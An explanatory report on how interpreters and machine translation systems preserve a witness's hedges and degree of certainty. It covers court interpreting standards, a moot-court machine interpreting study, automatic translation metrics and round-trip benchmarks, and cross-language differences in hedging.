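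Inexplicit testimony can be hard to translate faithfully because languages differ in what they require speakers to state. Korean speakers routinely leave out a subject that context supplies, so a witness can say *ttaeryeosseoyo* ("hit") without saying who hit whom. English needs a subject. "He hit her" makes an accusation the witness may not have meant, while "somebody hit somebody" sounds evasive in a way the Korean does not. The Judicial Council of California tells interpreters to keep a fragmentary answer as fragmentary as the original. If they can't, they should tell the judge they need to clarify the answer with the witness, which takes time but is better than guessing.

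Non-standard language is even harder to render faithfully. Angermeyer points to research on the difficulty of dubbing African American English into German. No German dialect has the same speakers or history, so any choice of dialect adds associations that the original lacked.

Hesitations and hedges are easier to carry over. In Hale's listening tests, renderings that kept the weak features of the Spanish were rated similarly to the original. But an interpreter still has to recognise what purpose a feature serves. The Judicial Council wants every repetition kept in "I, I, I didn't see it" because the repetitions show hesitation. But it accepts "she kept on talking" for a phrase that literally means "she was talking and talking", because some languages repeat words for emphasis.

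The translatability study also concludes that a rendition is inevitably the interpreter's own, based on how they understood the speaker. That is a good reason not to promise a court a rendering free of the interpreter's judgment, but it doesn't justify dropping an "I think" that English can easily express. Interpreters can reproduce some features of a speaker's manner and not others, so their duty should vary with the feature.

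### Weak style and prejudice

Angermeyer accepts that style affects credibility but uses this to argue against Hale's conclusion. Listeners think less of witnesses who speak in a "powerless" style, but the style doesn't show that those witnesses are less truthful or intelligent. Such judgments depend on stereotypes, particularly about non-native and non-standard speech, and Angermeyer considers them discriminatory. Interpreters who act out the style would take part in that discrimination.

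Hale says that an interpreter should ideally "perform like an actor", taking on the witness's accent, register and grammatical errors. She suggests making deliberate mistakes in English to match those in the original. Angermeyer replies that some of the "errors" in Hale's Spanish data are ordinary features of non-standard varieties. One is *dequeísmo*, as in *pienso de que* where standard Spanish has *pienso que* ("I think that"). If the interpreter turns this into "I thinks that", the jury hears somebody who can't speak properly, although the witness's neighbours may talk the same way.

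One reply is that smoothing a witness's style also misleads the court. Mikkelson imagines a witness who starts with "I don't know", then says "I suppose" and ends with "yes, I think I saw him there". An interpreter who gives only the last part keeps the hedge "I think" but hides how much the witness hesitated before saying it. If the witness is identifying a suspect, the omission protects the witness from prejudice but harms the defendant. Interpreters also don't know who is telling the truth, so they can't reserve this help for honest witnesses.

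This is a good argument against smoothing, which Angermeyer doesn't recommend. Angermeyer advises interpreters to know about the prejudice and not support it by enacting stereotyped styles. They can follow this advice and still render every step from "I don't know" to "I think".

It therefore helps to separate signs of how sure witnesses are from signs of their background. A jury can use "I suppose" to judge how far to rely on an identification. *Pienso de que* may suggest where the witness grew up or how long they spent at school, which has no bearing on whether they saw the suspect. An interpreter should keep the uncertainty but need not invent an English counterpart for the nonstandard grammar.

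Hesitation is the difficult case, because "um" can come from doubt, nerves or habit. Keeping it seems less risky than removing it. Jurors know from everyday English that people say "um" for many reasons, but they can't take account of one that the interpreter removed. An interpreter in the study by Yi and colleagues kept hesitations after seeing barristers use them "to push harder in cross". Such pressure is unpleasant for the witness, but the same barrister would push a hesitant English speaker.

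Angermeyer also argues more broadly that no amount of interpreter training can bring true equality to people who don't speak the court's language. That may well be right. But prejudice against hesitant speakers also harms English-speaking witnesses, and interpreters could at most hide it in the cases they work on. Courts would therefore need to address it with jurors, perhaps through instructions from the judge.

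### What courts ask of interpreters

California's rule 2.890(b) requires interpreters to work "without embellishing, omitting, or editing". The Judicial Council's 2013 guidance applies this rule to uncertainty. Interpreters must include false starts and self-corrections so that the judge and jury can assess the witness's "degree of certainty and precision". They must not add "well", "probably" or "I think". They should not translate a single word as "eyeglasses or spectacles", because this would make a confident witness seem to hesitate between two words.

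The Judicial Council disagrees with Hale about performance, saying that "Interpreters are not actors". It advises them to convey timidity or forcefulness through moderate changes of voice, and to tone down an outburst slightly, since the judge and jury can also watch the witness. It also advises them generally not to imitate a stutter, on the assumption that everyone will notice it anyway. This advice depends on the court being able to see and hear the witness. It works less well if jurors hear the interpreter through headphones, and not at all if they only read a translation.

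California's revised guidance for interpreters took effect on 21 February 2025, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Required Ethics Training*. The council's 2024 draft of that guidance still tells interpreters to conserve "all elements of the source message" and to avoid being overly dramatic. Australia, where Hale was one of the main contributors to the national standards, has gone further towards her position. Those standards cover accuracy of "content and manner", hesitancies, tone and register, according to Slator's *Court Interpreting in Australia Gets Boost From Updated National Standards*. Even so, Yi and colleagues find that professional codes give interpreters little practical help with nuances of style.

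### Machine interpreting in a moot court

A court should receive the same impression of a witness whether a person or a program interprets the testimony. A program can't take an oath, so the people who chose to use it must be responsible for a bad rendering.

Hale doubts that machines can render testimony faithfully. In Open Forum's *Lost in translation* (2026), she says that a machine processes patterns without understanding meaning, and that an expert must check whatever it produces. Researchers can test whether a machine's output gives listeners the right impression, even though it is hard to establish whether the machine understands. They should compare that output with the work of the interpreters courts actually use. The same article describes a trial in the Supreme Court of Victoria, with no AI involved, in which more than 200 interpreting errors came to light. Lawyers argued that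 the errors had distorted an Arabic-speaking witness's evidence.

The University of Surrey's project *The Artificial Court Interpreter* (December 2024 to December 2027) is studying whether machines could interpret in legal settings. *AI, technology and the spoken word* (Braun and Singureanu, 2026) presented early results in April. Law students and native speakers staged moot court hearings in English and Romanian, with opening speeches, examination of witnesses and closing speeches. The scripts included natural features of speech and deliberate difficulties of terminology and register. Braun and Singureanu gave the system, which they do not name, 400 general legal terms and some proper names, but did not tune it to the case.

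They scored the output with the NTR model, a scheme from live subtitling that weights errors by severity. In their worked example, a minor error counts as 0.25 points, a standard one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. The table gives the weighted errors per 100 words.

| | Substitutions | Omissions | Style and register | Correctness | Additions | **Total** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, English to Romanian | 4.19 | 0.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 6.37 |
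| Consecutive, English to Romanian | 2.86 | 3.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 8.86 |
| Consecutive, Romanian to English | 3.54 | 7.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 12.38 |

Subtracting each total from 100 gives accuracy scores of 93.63%, 91.14% and 87.62%. The lowest score is for Romanian into English, the direction an English court would need for a Romanian witness's answers. Omissions account for about three fifths of the errors in that direction. Professional conference interpreters scored about 98% on the same scale in another study, but they interpreted different speeches, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide.

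The machine did better in simultaneous mode, whereas the human interpreters Yi and colleagues tested preserved manner better in consecutive mode. The machine may have had easier material in the simultaneous test. Braun and Singureanu's example from that test is a set explanation of the law, and many of the worst failures they list are short questions to a witness. "Can you tell the court whether you have children?" became "Children." The system produced nothing for "Where had you been earlier that day?" A human interpreter who missed the question should ask the judge to have it repeated, but a witness relying on the system could wait in silence and look evasive.

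Some errors changed force or register. "You may read it" became "Maybe you read it", which turns permission into a guess, but the translation still scored 92 on one automatic measure. In the explanation of the law, "the evidence satisfies you" became something closer to "the evidence pleases you". The system also addressed the court with the informal Romanian "you", which is far too familiar for a judge.

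The low figure of 0.40 for style and register into English is not evidence that the machine preserved the witness's manner. If the system skips an answer, it also skips the hedges in it, and the assessor records an omission. An overall error rate doesn't show how many of a witness's hedges survived. To show that, Braun and Singureanu would need to count the opportunities to keep each feature, as Yi and colleagues did, and report how often the system kept it.

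These results come from one system, and speech translation is improving quickly, so the error rates may already be out of date. Braun and Singureanu also describe a World Health Organization evaluation of machine interpreting, published in 2025, in which only one of 90 segments reached the pass mark. The assessors called the delivery monotonous. A newer system might translate every word correctly and still speak in a flat voice, which can make a frightened witness sound indifferent.

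### ChatGPT and a witness's letter

Courts already receive written machine translations. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's commentary, quotes a decision of 5 October 2026 by the First-tier Tribunal, which hears immigration and asylum appeals in the United Kingdom. The appellant was challenging the refusal of a protection claim. A witness known as YR had written a letter certifying that the appellant was one of the Muslim Brotherhood's "distinguished members".

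The judge noticed an odd sentence at the end of the letter, offering to adapt it to a formal affidavit format or "more neutral wording". YR had first told the judge that his daughter translated the letter. When asked about AI, he said that he had written it in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it into English, and had his daughter compare the two versions to check that the meaning was the same. The judge thought it unfortunate that the appellant's solicitors had filed the letter without noticing the sentence. The letter also lacked a statement of truth, the formal declaration that its contents are true.

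A person had been involved in the translation, so nobody argued that the letter deserved less weight because of ChatGPT. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide how reliable such translations are, and the case is weak support for relying on one.

The objection to YR's evidence was that it went further than the appellant's own account of their involvement. The strength of a word like "distinguished" matters in such a dispute, and a translator can easily change it. Nothing Lee quotes suggests that ChatGPT did so here. But the only reported check came from the witness's daughter, and someone checking whether two texts mean the same thing may compare only the facts. It would be better for an independent translator to compare the strength and tone of the Arabic and the English as well, which requires the solicitors to keep and file the original.

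### The missing jury experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment in which mock jurors judge the same testimony interpreted by a machine and by a human. Braun and Singureanu call studies of how users receive AI interpreting a "critical research need". The Surrey project plans to test lay users' and legal professionals' comprehension and ask about their perceptions, which would fill part of the gap. Research on the rest could follow *The effect of interpreting modes on witness credibility assessments*, in which Hale, Martschuk and colleagues showed different groups of jurors a simulated trial in different interpreting modes.

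A comparison of machines and people would have to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the voice. If jurors distrust the machine version, they may be reacting to a missing hedge, a synthetic voice or the knowledge that a computer is speaking. Researchers could have an actor read the machine's words and a synthetic voice read the human interpreter's, alongside the two ordinary versions. They could also tell only some jurors which words came from a machine. They would need several interpreters and voices so that the result did not depend on one unpleasant voice.

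The experiment would also need two baselines. Speakers of the source language should hear the original testimony, to show what impression the interpreting should preserve. Other jurors should hear the witness give the same testimony directly in English, because verbatim interpreting can itself change how a witness comes across, as happened in the experiment with children testifying through an interpreter.

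Average credibility would be a poor main measure. It would be better to record each witness twice, once sure and once unsure of the key fact, and ask how certain the witness seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. The results might look like these invented ones:

| | Sure witness | Unsure witness | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, heard by Spanish speakers | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
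| Human interpreter | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Machine | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 |

The averages are identical, but jurors relying on this machine could not tell a confident witness from a doubtful one. The human interpreter would have preserved two thirds of the difference between the two witnesses.

Measuring verdicts would take many more people. In the experiment with Hispanic jurors, hesitations and hedges in interpreted testimony changed the conviction rate by 13 percentage points. Researchers would need about 220 jurors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large at the usual 5% significance level. The Australian trial with 447 jurors and three versions had about 150 per version, so an experiment of that size could easily miss a difference in verdicts between machine and human interpreting.

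## How faithfulness across languages is measured

Playing a translation to listeners is the most direct way to find out what impression it leaves, but testing one piece of testimony can take hundreds of people. Developers who want to compare dozens of models in thirty languages use cheaper methods that score the text without listeners. These methods catch changes of content fairly well but are less reliable at detecting a dropped hedge or the wrong level of politeness.

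### Comparison with a reference translation

The oldest automatic scores need a *reference*, a human translation of the same text. BLEU, the most widely used, splits the machine's output into overlapping chunks of one word, two words, and so on. It calculates what share of the chunks of each length also occur in the reference, combines these shares into one score, and lowers the score if the output is too short. A similar score, chrF, compares sequences of characters, so a word with a slightly different ending still counts as a partial match.

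Suppose the reference for the road-accident witness's statement is "I think the poor man had already stopped the car." Two machine outputs would match it as follows.

| Output | Single words | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the poor man had already stopped the car" | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 6 of 8 |
| "I believe the poor fellow had stopped the car by then" | 7 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 |

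BLEU can score a translation that turns doubt into knowledge far higher than one that keeps the doubt. If the reference uses "think", BLEU counts "know" and "believe" equally as mismatches. Extra references help, but no set of them covers every good translation. A reference also reflects its translator's habits. If the translator left out a "well", as court interpreters often do, a machine translation that keeps it scores lower.

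Overlap scores such as BLEU and chrF often disagree with better evidence. In *Mitrasamgraha* (2026), two experts' ratings of 100 machine translations from Sanskrit correlated only weakly with BLEU and chrF. For *SwiLTra-Bench*, Niklaus, Merane and colleagues (2025) trained six sizes of one model family on Swiss legal translation. The larger models did better on two neural-network scores but tended to do worse on BLEU and chrF.

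### Learned scores

COMET, which *COMET* (2020) introduced, replaces word matching with a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder trained on many languages turns each piece of the source, the machine translation and the reference into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context.
2. A pooling layer merges these into one list for each of the three texts.
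3. A second network takes the three lists and produces a quality score.

Researchers train the system on past human judgments. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes versions trained on three kinds of judgment: how much editing a translation needed, an overall rating on a continuous scale, and detailed marking of errors.

COMET should penalise "I believe the poor fellow" much less than BLEU does, because its encoder gives similar numbers to words with similar meanings. It also uses the source as well as the reference. But it can only learn to penalise what the raters penalised. If they gave high marks to fluent translations that dropped "I think", COMET will tend to do the same.

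*Omnilingual MT* (2026) compared automatic scores with human judgments and found that they mostly agreed, especially on invented content and reversed meanings. The scores were too high when a translation got only the key word wrong, since almost everything else in the sentence was right. They also missed problems of register and were biased toward literal translations. That bias would raise the score of "Well, look, sir", the word-for-word rendering that made a courteous witness sound testy.

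*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) measured how often translations with good automatic scores contain social mistakes. It checked translations by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro against a checklist covering register, honorifics and tact. Between 10.3% and 12.2% of the translations in the top quarter on an automatic score failed the checklist. In one case, the Indonesian translation of an executive's refusal in Bengali was fluent but too informal and blunt. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation, placed it in the top quarter, and two automated systems for marking errors found none.

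In 131 of 6,000 segments (2.2%), all three systems gave this kind of clean result to a translation that scored half marks or less on the checklist. These failures are the hardest to catch because adding more scores of the same kind doesn't reveal them.

### Marking errors

In *MQM* (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), an annotator marks each error in a translation and gives it a type, such as omission or wrong term, and a severity. Each error lowers the score. One common version takes off 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and sets the pass mark at 80.

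A translation can easily contain errors of stance and still reach that pass mark. If it starts from 100 points and makes four doubtful claims sound certain, it loses 20 points when the annotator calls each change major, and it still passes with 80. If the annotator calls the changes minor, it scores 96.

The list of error types also matters, because annotators tend to look for what is on it. *LQM* (2026) extends the usual list with types for lost illocutionary force, misused discourse markers, and language that is more or less formal than the situation requires. An annotator using it can record that a lawyer's "so" has become "next".

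Even with a good list, an MQM score counts failures but not the opportunities for failure. One lost hedge carries the same penalty whether the text has one hedge or thirty. Yi and colleagues avoided this problem by counting both when they scored court interpreters.

### Model judges

Trained annotators are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. A *model judge* receives the source and the translation, sometimes with a reference, and returns a score or a list of errors. In the Sanskrit study, scores from a judge called GEMBA agreed with the experts' judgments clearly better than BLEU and chrF scores did, whether or not GEMBA was given a reference.

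A model used as a judge penalises different things depending on its instructions. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) used three small models to judge whether a sentence kept its meaning after a machine translated it into another language and back. On 300 examples, the judges' average score had a correlation of 0.78 with the average of three professional linguists. The judges also agreed with each other more than the linguists did (0.82 against 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect). However, their instructions were not to penalise differences in "wording, register, or stylistic choices" if the meaning survived. The 0.78 is therefore good evidence that such judges can grade meaning, but little evidence about whether they can grade register. The judges' close agreement also doesn't show that they are right, since three similar models can make the same mistakes.

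Model judges can miss the difference between "must" and "should". Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, planted errors in translated manuals for farm machinery and had the model Clef judge whether English versions kept the same meaning. Clef treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as equivalent. On a small sample of weakened obligations, it agreed with Oksanen's reading only 44% of the time. A judge that misses this difference may well miss the one between "I think" and "I know". Researchers can check by giving it pairs of sentences that differ only in those phrases. Model judges can also disagree with people about whether an answer is safe, which matters when comparing refusals.

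A judge also has to know the language. If the model under test is the strongest Quechua translator, there is no better model to grade it. Researchers have returned to an old technique largely because it avoids this problem.

### Round-trip translation

In *round-trip translation*, a model translates an English text into another language. It then translates the result back into English in a separate request that doesn't include the original. A judge compares the two English texts. This requires no reference translation, and the judge needs to know only English.

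Burkert and colleagues sent 100 short English texts through 29 languages in this way. Twenty-six of the texts test discourse and pragmatics, including hedging, irony and who said what. One illustrative item is a deniable accusation, in which the speaker says "I'm not saying he lied" and then adds that the man's figures don't quite agree with the source documents. A returned version gets full marks if it disclaims only a formal accusation and keeps the mismatch. "I'm not saying he lied; the figures just don't match" gets 3 out of 5 because it loses the hint of dishonesty.

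In a search for harder items, many supposed difficulties turned out to be easy for a leading model. When text was translated out of English and back, the force of words such as "may" and "must" was almost unchanged, as were idioms and numbers. The model more often failed to preserve who did what, so that "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed". The result for "may" and "must" is encouraging for hedges, but it shows only that the English "may" came back as "may". It does not show whether the Finnish or Fijian version, which is what readers see, carries the same hedge.

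### The Lost in Translation benchmark

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) introduces a harsher test called Lost in Translation. The model translates each of 200 English texts through four languages in a row and then back into English. It repeats this for eight language sequences, for a total of 1,600 round trips. The East Asian sequence, for example, runs through Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and the South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani.

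Pragmatics accounts for 60% of the texts, academic abstracts for 20% and informal language for 20%. The 120 texts on pragmatics divide into:

- 28 on politeness and formality
- 26 on speech acts and what the speaker intends
- 24 on truth conditions and what follows logically from a statement
- 21 on unstated meaning
- 21 on the links between sentences

The 24 texts on truth conditions test propositional content as defined earlier, and the other 96 test something beyond it. Each model receives an instruction to preserve meaning, tone and register. A judge, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, then compares the original with the returned English and lists the errors. Each error deducts 1, 5 or 25 points under MQM.

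The table gives average scores for one closed model, Gemini 3 Flash, and three strong open models, whose weights anyone can download. "High" and "medium" refer to how much training text exists for the languages involved. The African and South American sequences make up the low-resource group.

| | High | Medium | Africa | South America | **Low-resource average** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 66.4 | 75.4 |
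| Qwen3.5-397B (reasoning) | 88.9 | 85.1 | 58.5 | 28.9 | 43.7 |
| GLM-5 (reasoning) | 88.5 | 84.5 | 49.1 | 3.9 | 26.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B (no reasoning) | 87.6 | 84.2 | 74.8 | 3.5 | 39.2 |

The best open models thus fall from above 88 to below 50. The average covers two low-resource sequences with very different results. Gemma 4 nearly reaches the pass mark in the African sequence but returns almost nothing usable from the South American one. The problem there is presumably Quechua or Guarani, since such models handle Portuguese and Spanish easily, but a chain doesn't show which.

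Chains of translations also magnify small losses. If a model kept 95% of the meaning in each of five translations, only 77% would remain at the end (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Scores from these chains are therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles a single translation. Burkert and colleagues used one language at a time and still found a steep penalty for languages with little training text, though the penalty is shrinking with successive model releases.

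Informal language was the hardest category. On average, the models translated 31% of informal texts back with a score of 80 or more, compared with 62% for truth conditions and 56% for politeness and formality. Skorobogat and colleagues say that letting a model reason before it answers often hurts informal translation, but their results are mixed. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's pass rate on informal texts fell from 37% to 28%, while GLM-5's rose from 33% to 46%.

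The small gap between politeness and truth conditions is hard to interpret. Models may carry politeness almost as well as facts, or translating the text back into English may remove many of their politeness mistakes.

### Six models and a correlation of 0.94

To show that the method measures something users care about, Skorobogat and colleagues compared its ranking of models with the ranking by user ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This comparison used simple round-trip translations through seven languages, one at a time, instead of the eight chains.

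The figure rests on six model variants: Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without reasoning. The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of variants and *d* is the difference between a variant's two ranks. With six variants, 0.94 means that Σd² = 2, so the two rankings are identical except that one pair of neighbours has swapped places. Only 6 of the 720 possible orderings match that well or better, which gives the reported p-value of 0.008. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. But if another pair of neighbours swapped places, the correlation would drop to 0.89, and two variants of the same model are not really independent. Skorobogat and colleagues themselves offer the correlations as signs of direction, not as tests that stand alone.

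LMArena voters also choose the answer they prefer, and few are likely to check whether a translation preserves a hedge. The correlation is therefore better evidence that round-trip translation measures general ability in a language than that it measures faithful stance.

Two common multilingual benchmarks matched user ratings of the same six variants much less closely. MT-AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems translated into many languages, had a rank correlation of −0.09 with the ratings. INCLUDE, which asks multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge, had a correlation of −0.26. MT-AIME24 scores instead tracked scores on a similar test in English (0.94), and INCLUDE scores tracked scores on an English test of general knowledge (0.83).

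Skorobogat and colleagues also sorted models' mistakes by hand. In French, Russian and Thai, every mistake that one Qwen model made on MT-AIME24 came from faulty reasoning rather than from misunderstanding the question. On INCLUDE, more than 96% of its mistakes in Bengali and Chinese were gaps in knowledge. Most models also reasoned in English whatever the language of the question. This is good evidence that such benchmarks mostly measure reasoning and recall, and it doesn't depend on six data points. A model with a higher multilingual score may therefore be better at algebra without being any better at conveying what a witness said.

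### What a round trip can hide

The choice between a formal and an informal "you" is lost when a text is translated back into English, which has only one form. In Braun and Singureanu's moot court experiment, the system addressed the court with the informal Romanian "you", which translates back to the same "you" as in the original. An evaluator comparing the two English texts can't detect the error, however strict its instructions about register. A better test would start in German and go through French, since both languages make the distinction.

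Round-trip translation can detect changes in formality that English does express. *XFORMAL* (2021) used Amazon's translation service to translate English sentences into other languages and back. Formal sentences stayed formal, while informal ones usually came back somewhat more formal. The result doesn't show whether the shift happened in the first translation or the second. *SemMT* (2020) also notes this general weakness of the method.

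An error in the back-translation can also cancel out an error in the translation. Oksanen tested this with versions of the farm manuals in 24 languages, containing 5,332 planted errors, some of which weakened an obligation from "must" to "should" or "may". A small model, EuroLLM-1.7B, then translated the altered text back into English. Before any extra training, 94% of the weakened obligations still showed in the model's English. After it was trained on other manuals from the same manufacturer, only 30% did, and the model restored the original obligation in 62% of cases. In one example, an Estonian manual said that used oil "should" be collected, and the model translated this as "must".

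The trained model had learned what such manuals normally say. Its COMET score on unaltered text rose from 80.0 to 84.9, so a manufacturer choosing by that score would have picked the model that hides more errors. As an alternative, Oksanen trained the same model to read both languages and report differences. It caught 96% of the weakened obligations, but on real Finnish translations, 19 of the 20 alerts that Oksanen checked were false, often because the model read an ordinary Finnish form of obligation as "should".

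Skorobogat and colleagues argue that current models largely overcome the classic objections to round-trip translation. They ran 60 difficult texts, including idioms, ambiguous words and shifts of register, through the same eight sequences. The ranking of models closely matched the ranking on the main benchmark, with a correlation of 0.95. This is weak evidence about whether errors cancel out, because both tests score only the final English text and would miss any error that a later translation had repaired.

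Their manual inspection, which is more relevant, found that strong models often preserved awkwardness in an intermediate translation instead of repairing it. Before its extra training, Oksanen's model behaved similarly, hiding only 3% of the weakened obligations. Cancellation may therefore be uncommon in ordinary text but a serious risk in formulaic text, such as much of the text in legal documents, where a model strongly predicts what comes next. Using a different model to translate back should help, as would asking a bilingual person to read a sample of the intermediate translations.

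A literally correct hedge is a harder problem because no translation error has occurred. In the earlier example of languages A and B, "I think" signals much more doubt in B. A sentence translated from A to B and back returns word for word and gets a perfect score, even though the speaker seemed much less certain to readers in B than they really were. In the other direction, readers in A discount a hedge that the speaker meant seriously. Better models and stricter judges won't solve this because the original and returned texts are identical, so someone has to ask readers of the intermediate translation how certain the speaker sounds.

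### The critique of metrics for interpreting

Researchers have begun to apply BLEU, COMET and similar automatic scores to interpreters and speech translation systems. In *What do the metrics mean?* (January 2026), Downie and Moorkens object to this on broader grounds. They argue that all these scores implicitly define quality as how closely the output reflects chosen features of the source, a definition that leaves out what the people in the room needed the interpreting for.

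People who agree on a criterion can mean different things by it. At one interpreted philosophy conference, every client interviewed named fidelity to the original meaning as the most important quality, but no two agreed on what fidelity meant. Researchers disagree too. One study of church interpreters treated added linking words as a help to the congregation, while another counted similar additions as errors.

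Downie and Moorkens also question the usual proof that a metric works, its agreement with human raters. Agreement tends to be higher when the raters follow a highly structured scoring guide. They suggest that such guides make people judge more like machines by removing context from the decision. If they are right, a high correlation may partly reflect how the researchers set up the human ratings. The same may be true of M-GATE's 0.78, since its linguists and model judges used the same scoring guide.

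They conclude that automatic metrics are not viable measures of interpreting quality on their own. They still consider the metrics useful for comparing machine systems, for giving a first impression to consider alongside other evidence, and for testing hypotheses on large collections of interpreted speech.

The critique is most convincing for settings such as medical consultations, where interpreting succeeds if the patient and doctor understand each other, and an added explanation may help. It applies less fully to testimony. A court wants to hear what the witness said and how, so the relationship between source and rendering is a large part of the purpose. Downie and Moorkens also say that interpreted situations are not repeatable. That is true of real situations, but the Australian researchers showed the same staged trial to hundreds of mock jurors and measured the effect on them. A test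 can therefore be tied to a particular purpose and still produce numbers.

### A worked test of one hedged sentence

A shorter version of the testimony is *Yo creo que el coche ya había parado* ("I think the car had already stopped"). A tester could score any English translation of it in three separate ways.

- **Content.** Two bilinguals answer one question: does the English say that the car was already at a standstill?
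- **Recovered form.** A different translation system turns the English back into Spanish. The rendering passes if *yo creo* or a close equivalent, such as *pienso que*, comes back.
- **Listener effect.** A hundred Spanish speakers hear the original, and a separate group of a hundred English speakers hears each rendering. They rate how sure the witness sounds, from 1 to 7.

Spanish and English speakers may use the rating scale differently, so every group also rates two fixed statements in its own language. One is plainly certain ("I watched it stop, and I have no doubt at all") and one plainly ignorant ("I have no idea whether it stopped"). The tester then works out where the testimony falls between them:

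position = (testimony − ignorant) / (certain − ignorant)

All the numbers that follow are invented. Spanish speakers rate the ignorant statement 1.5, the certain one 6.5 and the original testimony 5.0, so the testimony's position is (5.0 − 1.5) / (6.5 − 1.5) = 0.70. English speakers rate the two fixed statements 2.0 and 6.0. A rendering passes the listener effect test if its position is within 0.10 of the original's.

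| Rendering | Content | Recovered form | Rating | Position | Listener effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "I think the car had already stopped." | Pass | Pass | 4.0 | 0.50 | Fail |
| B. "I'm fairly sure the car had already stopped." | Pass | Fail | 4.8 | 0.70 | Pass |
| C. "The car had definitely already stopped." | Pass | Pass | 5.8 | 0.95 | Fail |
| D. "I'm fairly sure the car had almost stopped." | Fail | Fail | 4.8 | 0.70 | Pass |

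A, the literal translation, translates back into Spanish exactly, but in this invented example English speakers hear more doubt in "I think" than Spanish speakers hear in *yo creo*. B leaves the right impression but fails on form because it comes back as *estoy bastante seguro* ("I'm fairly sure"). In C, the return system restores *yo creo* because the phrase is so common in the witness testimony it was trained on, and this hides the error in the English translation. D preserves the witness's degree of certainty but changes what the witness said.

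A falls short of the original by 0.20, which is probably not noise. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between two positions would have a standard error of about 0.06.

Averaging the three results would give A, B and C two out of three each. A tester who checked only content and recovered form would pass A and C and reject B, even though B is the only rendering that states the right fact with the right degree of confidence.

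Whether a court should prefer A or B depends on whose impression it wants to match. B is better under Hale's standard, and A is better under California's guidance. C is wrong under both. Of the three scores, only the ratings from English-speaking listeners reveal the error.

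## Expressions of certainty and doubt

The invented ratings for *yo creo* were based on the assumption that a hedge can suggest more doubt in one language than its dictionary equivalent does in another. Studies of professional translators and accountants show that this happens with real texts and readers. Newer studies examine how sure language models sound in several languages, and whether people then rely on what the models tell them.

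### Hedges between English and German

English writers of popular science hedge much more than German ones. *To hedge or not to hedge* (Kranich, 2011) compared their use of epistemic modal markers, words such as "might" and "perhaps" that present a claim as only possible or probable. English writers particularly favoured markers of mere possibility, such as "maybe", while German writers tended to use markers of high probability, such as "probably". German translations of English articles fell in between. Kranich attributes this to translators partly adapting to German habits and partly carrying over the English ones.

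Kranich and Bicsár (2012), in *These forecasts may be substantially different from actual results*, made the same comparison for letters to shareholders, which open a company's annual report. They read every text closely instead of searching for a list of words, so they also caught phrases such as "we believe that".

| | English originals | German translations | German originals |
|---|---|---|---|
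| Words | 38,325 | 37,290 | 41,729 |
| Markers | 105 | 70 | 60 |
| Markers per 10,000 words | 27.4 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Markers about the past or present | 34 | 25 | 13 |
| Markers about the future | 71 | 45 | 47 |

The translations had 31% fewer markers per word than the English originals, and their rate did not differ significantly from that of letters written in German. Kranich and Bicsár count this as successful adaptation. If a translation kept as many hedges as the English, a German shareholder might well think the company was unsure of itself. But someone testing faithfulness by counting hedges would conclude that the translators had lost nearly a third of them.

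Who is right depends on why the writer hedged. One company wrote that its virtues were "perhaps" why it was among the world's most attractive employers, which sounds like an attempt not to boast. German readers probably lose little if the translation drops that "perhaps". In the same letter, the company wrote that economic activity was "likely to" level off. This hedge expresses real doubt about a forecast, which an investor would want to know about.

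Kranich and Bicsár tried to use tense to separate polite hedges from those that express doubt. A company usually knows its own past and present, so a hedge about them is more often polite, while nobody is certain about the future. If translators mainly dropped polite hedges, hedging should have decreased most in statements about the past and present. Per word, the translations had 24% fewer hedges in those statements and 35% fewer in statements about the future. The counts are too small for that gap to mean much, and Kranich and Bicsár did not match each translated sentence with its source. Still, the figures don't support the idea that translators remove only polite hedges and keep those that express doubt.

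The markers that remained in the translations also changed form. Verbs such as "we expect" or "we believe" made up 58 of the 105 markers in the English letters and 20 of the 70 in the translations. Other phrases, a group that seems to include "it is to be expected that", doubled from 17 to 34. In Hyland's terms, the translations still express limited commitment, but the writer is less present in them, and a reader can no longer tell who holds the expectation.

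Writers can hurt themselves by hedging too little or too much. Kranich and Bicsár describe earlier research in which hedged texts persuaded readers of controversial ideas more easily and made their writers seem warmer, but readers who thought the hedging excessive doubted the writer's competence. If "excessive" means more than readers are used to, even a translator who keeps every hedge can make the author seem less competent to readers who are used to fewer.

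### What accountants read into "probable"

Accounting standards use words such as "probable" and "remote" to set out what a company must report, so it matters whether readers in different countries attach the same likelihood to them. In the early 1990s, Davidson and Chrisman studied translations of such expressions in Canadian accounting and auditing standards. According to *Auditors interpretations of `in-isolation' verbal probability expressions*, they and several other researchers asked people to put a number on each phrase out of context. Others in the field cite Davidson and Chrisman's work as strong evidence that translated standards do not keep their original meaning.

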